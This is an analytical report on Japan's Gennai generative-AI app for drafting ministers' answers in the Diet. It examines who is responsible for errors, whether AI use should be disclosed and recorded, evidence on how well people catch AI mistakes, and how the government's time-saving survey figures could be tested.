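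His promise about checking did not rule out using AI text unchanged. He said staff revise the text and confirm the details before it reaches him, and that the government should avoid using AI output unchanged "wherever possible", in SendTech Times's paraphrase. He added that any text used directly would need even closer checking. The Digital Agency's October principles are firmer, since they tell officials not to adopt the app's output as it stands.

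Matsumoto also said that he reads a prepared answer in plenary sittings but speaks in his own words in committee. This is a good defence for committees, where a lawmaker can press a minister who doesn't understand the subject. It is weaker for plenary sittings, where he had made his disclosure six days earlier. Speaking freely also risks inaccuracy, because a minister who departs from the text may say something that nobody has checked.

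In September, Chen Jingjing of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made a much more hostile criticism in People's Daily Online, calling Gennai a tool for laundering history. Chen argued that its document collection starts in May 1947 to leave out records of Japan's wars and colonial rule, and that official text written with AI will spread from government publications into the training data of other models. Chen gives no evidence that anyone chose the date for this purpose. The current constitution took effect and the first Diet under it opened that month, so it is a natural starting point for a collection of Diet minutes. The models also learned from far more than Japanese government files. But part of the criticism is valid for any subject, because comparing a draft with the government's own documents cannot expose a mistake that the government has kept repeating. Officials also need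 outside sources for disputed questions of history or science.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

Article 66 of the constitution makes the Cabinet collectively responsible to the Diet for how it uses executive power. A minister who reads out a false figure is therefore politically responsible for it, even if an official or AI wrote it. The Digital Agency likewise says that ministers and other speakers who use drafts from the app give their answers on their own responsibility, after officials have examined and coordinated the draft. An official who missed the mistake may have to explain it inside the ministry, but has no separate responsibility to the Diet for the minister's answer.

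The penalties are mostly political too. A minister answering a question is not a sworn witness, so a false answer is not perjury. Lawmakers can demand a correction, hold up a committee's business or move a legally non-binding motion against the minister. If the House of Representatives passes a no-confidence motion, the whole Cabinet must resign unless the prime minister dissolves the chamber within ten days, but a misquoted survey is very unlikely to lead to such a vote.

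A mistake can still do a government serious harm. On 29 January 2018 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe told the House of Representatives Budget Committee that, according to labour ministry data, employees in the discretionary work system worked shorter hours than ordinary employees. The ministry had compared answers to two different questions. It had asked ordinary employees, but not those in the discretionary system, about their longest day of overtime in the month. Abe withdrew the statement on 14 February, and the government later took its planned extension of the system out of its labour bill.

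That error did not involve a language model. The number came from a real ministry survey, and the government had used the same comparison in the Diet in 2015, so a check for contradictions might well have missed the fault. Someone had to read the questionnaire to find it.

Speakers usually correct an answer by making a statement in the same sitting or a later one. The chambers' rules also let them request changes to the wording of the minutes but not the meaning, so a substantive mistake stays on the record and the correction appears elsewhere. An official who searches the minutes may find the original answer and miss the correction. When a minister corrects an answer, staff should therefore add the correction to the reference library entry the same day, or the app may offer the uncorrected answer as a precedent.

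In a September article, Chen referred to Matsumoto as the digital minister "at the time", so a successor must now defend Matsumoto's statement about fact-checking.

### Disclosure and records

Ministers have no general duty to tell the Diet that AI drafted an answer. The agency's principles for the app, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports them, cover checking and responsibility but not disclosure to lawmakers. Umemura learned about Gennai's part in the answer she received because she asked.

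The argument against a duty to disclose AI use is that ministers have never had to say who wrote their answers. A lawmaker doesn't learn whether a second-year official or a bureau chief drafted the text, and holds the minister to it either way. If most divisions used the app, disclosure on every answer would also soon mean little. The argument for a duty is that AI drafting carries a known risk and so calls for known precautions. A lawmaker who knows that a model wrote the first draft can ask where a figure came from, and a researcher can compare such answers with others. A record of AI use that lawmakers could ask to see would meet most of this need without a label on each answer.

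Such a record would also protect the people who have to speak in parliament. In January 2026 Craig Guildford, then chief constable of West Midlands Police in England, had to correct his evidence to a parliamentary committee. His force had supported a ban on visiting Israeli football fans with a report that cited an earlier match that never took place. Guildford had told the committee that the error came from a web search and that the force did not use AI. He later wrote that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and apologised. A note of how the officer had found the match would have prevented Guildford's mistaken denial.

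Japan's public records law covers documents that officials make or obtain in their work, provided their organisation uses them and the ministry holds them. A finished answer clearly qualifies. The government's guideline on managing records lists prepared questions and answers among the Diet documents that ministries normally keep for ten years. Outsiders can sometimes read these documents. For example, a lawyer's website has the Justice Ministry's 2025 reply to Katsuo Yakura, including the notes below the spoken text.

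The status of the first AI draft is less certain. It becomes a document that the organisation uses if the drafter sends it to a superior for approval, but the ministry may regard it as a personal working note if the drafter rewrites it alone. Even for shared drafts, the guideline allows ministries to keep papers from an intermediate stage for less than a year if they had no effect on the decision. An AI draft that supplied the main line of the answer did affect the decision, so it should not qualify, but a ministry could easily treat it like a typing correction.

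Prompts are harder still to obtain. Ministries log what staff enter into Gennai, mainly to supervise the system, and citizens may not be able to request those logs even though administrators can search them. In a dispute over an answer, the prompt might be the best evidence of whether an official had told the app to avoid the question. The ministry would need to save it with the final text, where a later reader would look for it. The Justice Ministry's answers already have a heading that names the committee, the lawmaker and the department that wrote the text, so adding a line about AI would take no extra paperwork.

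### How well people catch errors in AI text

The agency's safeguards depend on officials noticing what is wrong with a fluent draft, often at night. Research on doctors gives reason to doubt that officials will do this reliably. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 doctors to answer patients' messages in a simulated inbox using AI drafts, and put errors in some of the drafts. The doctors missed most of the errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

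This task is close to Diet work, since a qualified person receives a drafted reply and is responsible for sending it. But the doctor works alone, with no bureau chief to read the reply next, and the simulation put no real patient at risk. Several readers should catch more errors than one if they check independently. If each assumes that the previous reader opened the sources, a draft with four signatures may have been checked only once.

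People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. One group could consult correct advice from a model, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average scores were about 85% with the correct advice and 73% with the flawed advice. The comparison measures how much bad advice harms trained people's performance, but it doesn't show that they would have done better without AI, because both groups had it.

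Knowledge of the subject seems to matter when checking a draft. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. These are self-reports, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they fit the worry about junior officials, who will often be the first to read the app's draft and have the least experience to judge it.

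Mistakes have also survived review in finished government documents. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report to Australia's employment department. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knew the literature, had noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, and the department said the recommendations still stood. The firm and the department had far longer than one evening to check the report, but they missed the false references.

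Such cases are a poor guide to how often review fails, because nobody reports the errors that a careful official removed. They do show that a human signature is not enough by itself. Specific errors, such as a wrong date, are hard to spot at midnight, even though staff already know that the tools make mistakes. AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026) reports that some of the 6,439 officials who answered the government's first survey on the wide Gennai trial said the output was not always accurate or reliable.

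During the trial, the agency could test its reviewers by putting known errors into practice drafts, like the three in the overtime example, and recording which check caught each error and how long it took. Ministries could then shift their effort to the checks that work. For example, requiring reviewers to open the source for each figure may be more useful than adding another superior's approval.

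### Scrutiny and substance

People can object that AI drafting weakens parliament even if every fact in an answer is right. Lawmakers ask questions partly to make a minister and a ministry confront a problem. If officials can use a model to produce a defensible reply to any criticism with almost no effort, the ministry has less reason to reconsider or concede anything. The lawmaker sees only the finished text and can't tell whether anyone in the ministry thought about the problem. If a model also wrote the question, the minutes may record an exchange that neither side had thought through, which Matsumoto himself said would make debate meaningless. The danger is greatest in plenary sittings, where the minister reads from a text and the lawmaker has little chance to test whether the minister understands it.

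The supporters' best argument is that an earlier first draft leaves more time to check and improve it. At present, an official who spends the evening looking for old answers and finishes a draft at eleven has done little deliberating. The superiors who read it at midnight are tired, and the colleague in another ministry who knows the right figure may have gone home. If AI produces the first draft by half past seven, that colleague can still correct it, and someone has time to ask whether the ministry ought to say more than it did last year. Some Gennai users in the 2026 survey said they had used the time they saved to think more deeply or to do work they had never got round to. One said the work took longer with AI but welcomed it because it let them aim for a higher standard. These comments are self-reported and concern Gennai in general, not its use for parliamentary answers specifically.

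Both cases depend on how officials use the time they save. The government has promised a lighter workload and more careful answers, but officials who spend the saved time on more checks cannot also use it to go home early. There may be enough time for both on a night with few questions, but in the middle of the budget debates managers will have to choose. A rule that officials must finish certain checks before anyone leaves would put accuracy ahead of reducing overtime.

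Nick Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Cabinet Office*, a written reply to a parliamentary question, said that British officials who draft legislation most commonly use AI to check, critique and interrogate their drafts. Japanese officials could similarly write the main line of an answer themselves, then use the new app to check it for contradictions and suggest likely follow-up questions. This would save less typing, but an official who has already decided what the answer should say can better judge the problems the app flags than one who has only approved a draft the app wrote.

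## Measuring whether the tool saves time

Officials save time when the app drafts an answer, but they spend some of that time checking the draft. As of early December 2026, the government had not published a measurement of the net time saved on Diet answers. It had published counts of how often staff use Gennai and surveys of how much time they think it saves them.

### Usage logs from 2025

About 950 of the Digital Agency's roughly 1,200 staff used Gennai in its first three months, from May to July 2025, for a total of more than 65,000 uses. The agency took the average of 70 uses per person as a sign that generative AI had become a regular part of the work. But use was very uneven, with 184 people using it at least 100 times and 178 using it fewer than five times. Half of the division directors never used it. They had less reason to, because they approve more text than they write, but this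 also means that many reviewers had no experience of the tool's errors.

The logs count every prompt as one use, so an official who rewords a request six times and gives up adds more to the total than one who gets a good summary at the first attempt. Active users entered about 20 prompts each in the last week of May and about 11 in the last week of July. They may have learned to write better prompts or lost interest. The agency adds that staff transfers, busy periods such as Diet sessions and changes to the screens could also have affected the numbers.

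The search app for Diet answers can account for very little of this use, because at most 114 people can have tried it in those three months. The ten apps with the most users were all general tools such as chat, proofreading and translation, and the tenth had 114 users.

The logs are more useful as a check on survey answers. When the agency asked its staff about Gennai at the end of July 2025, 110 replied, and 80 of them (73%) said they used it daily or several times a week. But according to the logs, no more than 385 people, about a third of the staff, used it in any one week. Either frequent users were much more likely to reply, or people overstated how often they used it. The same doubt applies to the 79% who said Gennai made their work more efficient. A few respondents estimated how much time they saved, such as ten minutes on each set of meeting notes, but none of the published examples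 was about writing a Diet answer.

### The workshop and the government-wide survey

The agency has so far collected opinions on the drafting app itself. At the July 2026 workshop, 39 junior officials from 15 ministries tried the prototype in three-hour sessions and, according to the Digital Agency, commented on the screens and the functions they needed. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that about 80% of questionnaire respondents wanted to use the app after trying it. The article does not give the number of respondents or specify whether they were the workshop participants or the 102 experienced evaluators.

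People can want a tool that doesn't make them faster, for instance because it makes the work less tedious. Three hours would have been long enough for a timed test in which half the group answered an old question with the app and half without it, then the two halves swapped for a second question. The agency has not reported running such a test.

The first government-wide survey of Gennai received 6,439 replies between 21 August and 18 September 2026. The agency published the results on 30 October, the day it released the drafting app. It reported that 71.7% were satisfied, 54.4% saved at least an hour a week and the average saving was 1.83 hours. All three figures cover only the 3,078 respondents who used Gennai at least once a week, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026). Jiji Press's *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff*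 (2026) omitted this restriction and attributed the savings to over half of "the respondents". The weekly users who saved at least an hour make up about 26% of everyone who replied.

The agency did not ask the other 3,361 people about satisfaction or time. Of these, 2,012 (31.2% of all respondents) rarely or never used Gennai, and 1,349 had not registered. The most common reason for not using it was not knowing how, which 1,166 people cited. Another 994 regularly used a different AI service, so some of them may be saving time with that instead.

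To calculate the average, the agency replaced each range of answers with a single number, usually its midpoint.

| Change in weekly time on tasks done with Gennai | Share of weekly users | Hours assumed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours or more saved | 3.2% | 10 | 19.2 min |
| 5–10 hours saved | 5.2% | 7.5 | 23.4 min |
| 3–5 hours saved | 10.9% | 4 | 26.2 min |
| 1–3 hours saved | 35.1% | 2 | 42.1 min |
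| Less than an hour either way | 34.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Don't know | 10.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1–3 hours added | 0.6% | −2 | −0.7 min |
| 3 hours or more added | 0.1% | −3 | −0.2 min |
| **Average** | | | **110 min** |

The result depends a good deal on these choices. Using the bottom of each savings range instead of the midpoint lowers the average to about 75 minutes, and using the top raises it to about 145. The 8.4% of users who reported saving five hours or more account for nearly two fifths of the total. If people who use Gennai less than weekly save nothing with it, the average across all respondents is about 53 minutes a week.

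The survey is even weaker evidence about Diet answers. About 62% of the respondents worked in regional offices, which seldom write them. The survey took place between two Diet sessions, when ministries had few answers to prepare, and closed six weeks before the drafting app was released. Jiji Press's headline about reduced working hours overstates the result, because the agency asked only about time spent on tasks people use Gennai for. An official who saves two hours on translation could spend them on a policy paper and work the same total hours.

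Almost half of the weekly users (1,498) said they could produce a rough draft faster, which was the most common benefit reported. However, 949 had come across inaccurate or unreliable output, and 627 said correcting the output took effort. Respondents presumably allowed for that effort when they estimated their savings, but there is no way to check this from the survey.

The time AI saves on other work is also a poor guide to what it saves on Diet answers. The Digital Agency, working for the agriculture ministry, used AI to test more than 20 hypotheses against about 8,000 replies to a survey of rice farmers. It estimates that this took about three days, compared with two months for one official working by hand. A Diet answer involves far less bulk reading, and much of the work is getting several people to agree on a few sentences.

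### Trials in other governments

Most foreign figures also come from asking staff how much time they save, and the figures vary widely. The Star's *Malaysia's civil servants more productive with AI* (2025) reports an average saving of 2.5 hours a day in a survey of more than 16,500 Malaysian officials. Over a five-day week, that is almost seven times the Gennai estimate. Malaysian officials may have better tools or more suitable tasks, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference. A saving of 2.5 hours would be nearly a third of the working day, and ministries should be able to see it in what their staff produce.

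Australia's government gave 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies access to the office-software version of Microsoft Copilot from January to June 2024. Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day in large generative AI* (2024) notes that agencies nominated the participants rather than assigning them at random. Managers could therefore choose the people most likely to benefit. The Decoder reported that only 330 survey respondents provided the estimates of daily time savings on particular tasks. These estimates included 1.1 hours for summarising and an hour for creating documents. Some 69% said they worked faster, and 7% said they lost time to checking facts and reviewing content.

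Britain held a larger trial of Copilot in late 2024, with about 20,000 officials. In 2025 the Government Digital Service reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or about 2.2 hours a week, again based on what users said. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own use of Copilot more closely. It surveyed users, had them keep diaries, interviewed some, and compared people doing set tasks with and without the tool. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Their data analysis in Excel was slower and worse. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

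The trade department's results are less favourable partly because it assessed quality as well as time. Only a few people did the set tasks, and the software dates from 2024, so the results can't be used to predict how the drafting app will perform. But the method would suit Diet answers well. If an app summarises old answers quickly but its drafts need rewriting, it would do well in a survey about search even though a timed test of the whole job would show poor results.

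The newest British figure is close to Japan's. Civil Service World's *People Survey 2025* (2026) reported that 27% of respondents to the civil service's autumn 2025 staff survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The comparable Japanese figure is 26%, not 54.4%, because the British figure is a share of everyone who replied. The British question covered any AI that people used for work, while the Japanese one covered only Gennai, so the match may be a coincidence.

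Direct evidence also shows that people misjudge the time AI saves them. In an experiment in early 2025, the research organisation METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each of 246 tasks by 16 experienced software developers. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they used it. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the error in the developers' estimates is still a good reason to time officials instead of asking them how much time they save.

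### A break-even calculation

For a single answer, the net saving is the time saved on searching and writing, minus the time spent entering material in the app and the extra time checking. The figures below are invented, because the agency has published none. They compare a junior official with an unfamiliar question and an experienced one who has answered something similar.

| Assumed minutes per answer | Junior, without app | Junior, with app | Experienced, without app | Experienced, with app |
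|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the question and documents | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Finding past answers and sources | 45 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Writing or revising the text | 45 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Checking the text | 15 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| **Total** | **105** | **85** | **40** | **45** |

The junior official saves 20 minutes overall, and the experienced one loses five. The app saves the junior official 55 minutes of searching and writing but adds ten minutes of data entry, so the official breaks even if checking takes 45 minutes longer. The experienced official breaks even if checking takes only ten minutes longer, because there was little searching and writing to cut.

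Checking takes longer with the app in both cases because officials do some of the reading later. An official who looks up old answers by hand has already read them by the time the draft is finished. With the app, the official may not read them properly until the check.

The junior official's time saving is also easily lost. If one draft in ten takes the wrong line and the official loses an hour starting again, the average saving falls by six minutes per answer, to 14. If the app also suggests two follow-up questions that the division would not otherwise have covered, and each takes ten minutes, the answer takes the official six minutes longer than it would without the app.

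The easiest way to make the app appear to save more time is to check its answers less. If the junior official spent only 15 minutes on checking, as before, the saving would rise from 20 minutes to 45. In a test that recorded only time, this would look like a success even if the official missed most of the errors, as the doctors did in Biro's simulated inbox. Any figure for time saved should therefore come with the error rate for the same answers.

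### Why the last answer may still finish late

In 2016 the average ministry prepared 49 answers on the eve of a sitting. If the app saved 20 minutes on each, it would save about 16 hours of work in one evening. But a ministry is finished only when its last answer is ready, and that might still happen at the same time as before.

Suppose the last question reaches a division at 19:00. The official drafts an answer in two hours and sends it to another ministry at 21:00. The specialist there is busy with other answers until 22:30 and agrees to the text at 23:15. Superiors and the minister's secretary approve it by 01:00. If the app cuts the drafting to one hour, the text arrives at 20:00, but the specialist is still busy until 22:30, so the later steps happen at the same times as before. The drafter gets a free hour but probably can't go home, because the other ministry may ask for changes.

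If the specialist also uses the app and is free an hour earlier, at 21:30, the answer can be ready at midnight. The finish time changes only if the app saves time for the people the last answer depends on, so saving an hour on a question that arrived at noon doesn't affect it.

That hour can still be worth having, since the official who answered the noon question may leave at seven instead of eight. The personnel bureau's average of 6 hours 59 minutes would not show this gain, so judging the app only by when ministries finish could make it look useless even if it had reduced overtime for many people.

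The finish time also varies a good deal without the app. Its standard deviation was about 23 minutes across the bureau's five surveys from spring 2023 to spring 2026. If ministries finished at 01:05 on average in spring 2027, the 22-minute drop from 2026 would be within the normal range.

### The test in the 222nd session

The Digital Agency is testing the prototype's effectiveness, ease of use and output quality during the current session. It has not published a definition of "effective", and as of early December it had released no results. Once the session ends, it will have only a few weeks to analyse the trial and revise the app.

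Nihon Jiji Shimbun argued that the agency should show how much time the app saves and how much checking it adds. The agency could measure both by assigning questions at random. Each ministry already keeps a list of questions, so officials could use the app for even-numbered questions and answer the rest as before. For the rest, they should still be able to use the search and chat apps, which they will have in any case. The test would then show what the drafting app adds to Gennai, which the agency needs to know before it spends more on the app.

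Some officials would give up on the app halfway through an answer, especially late in the evening. The agency should still count those answers in the app's group. If it dropped them, it would be timing only the questions that the app handled well.

For each answer, the ministry would need to record when the division received the question, when the official had a full draft, when the draft went to superiors or other ministries, and when the last person approved it. The app could log some of these times, such as when the draft was exported to Word. Officials would have to note how long they spent checking, because much of that happens outside the app. The record should also show who corrected what and how many follow-up questions the division prepared. Experienced reviewers could grade a sample of the answers without knowing which began as AI drafts.

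Such a test need not be very large. If the time per answer has a standard deviation of an hour, which is a guess, the agency would need about 250 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 minutes. At 49 answers an evening, one average ministry would produce all 500 in about ten evenings, and ten ministries could produce them in one. The agency should need somewhat more than 500, because answers that the same division writes on the same night tend to run late together.

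A random test on live questions would require some officials to use an unfinished tool when they would rather not. They could switch back at any time, and every draft would still go through the normal checks, so the risk to the answers seems small. Ministries that refuse a random test could at least time their work for two weeks without the app and two weeks with it, though a change in the number or difficulty of questions could distort the comparison.

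The agency plans a second government-wide survey of Gennai for around January 2027. By then some respondents will have used the drafting app, so the agency could ask people who write Diet answers separate questions about that work and compare their replies with the logs. The survey will come too early to cover the budget debates, but the personnel bureau's next survey of Diet work could cover them if it takes place in February and March, as in recent years, and if ministries report which answers they drafted with the app.
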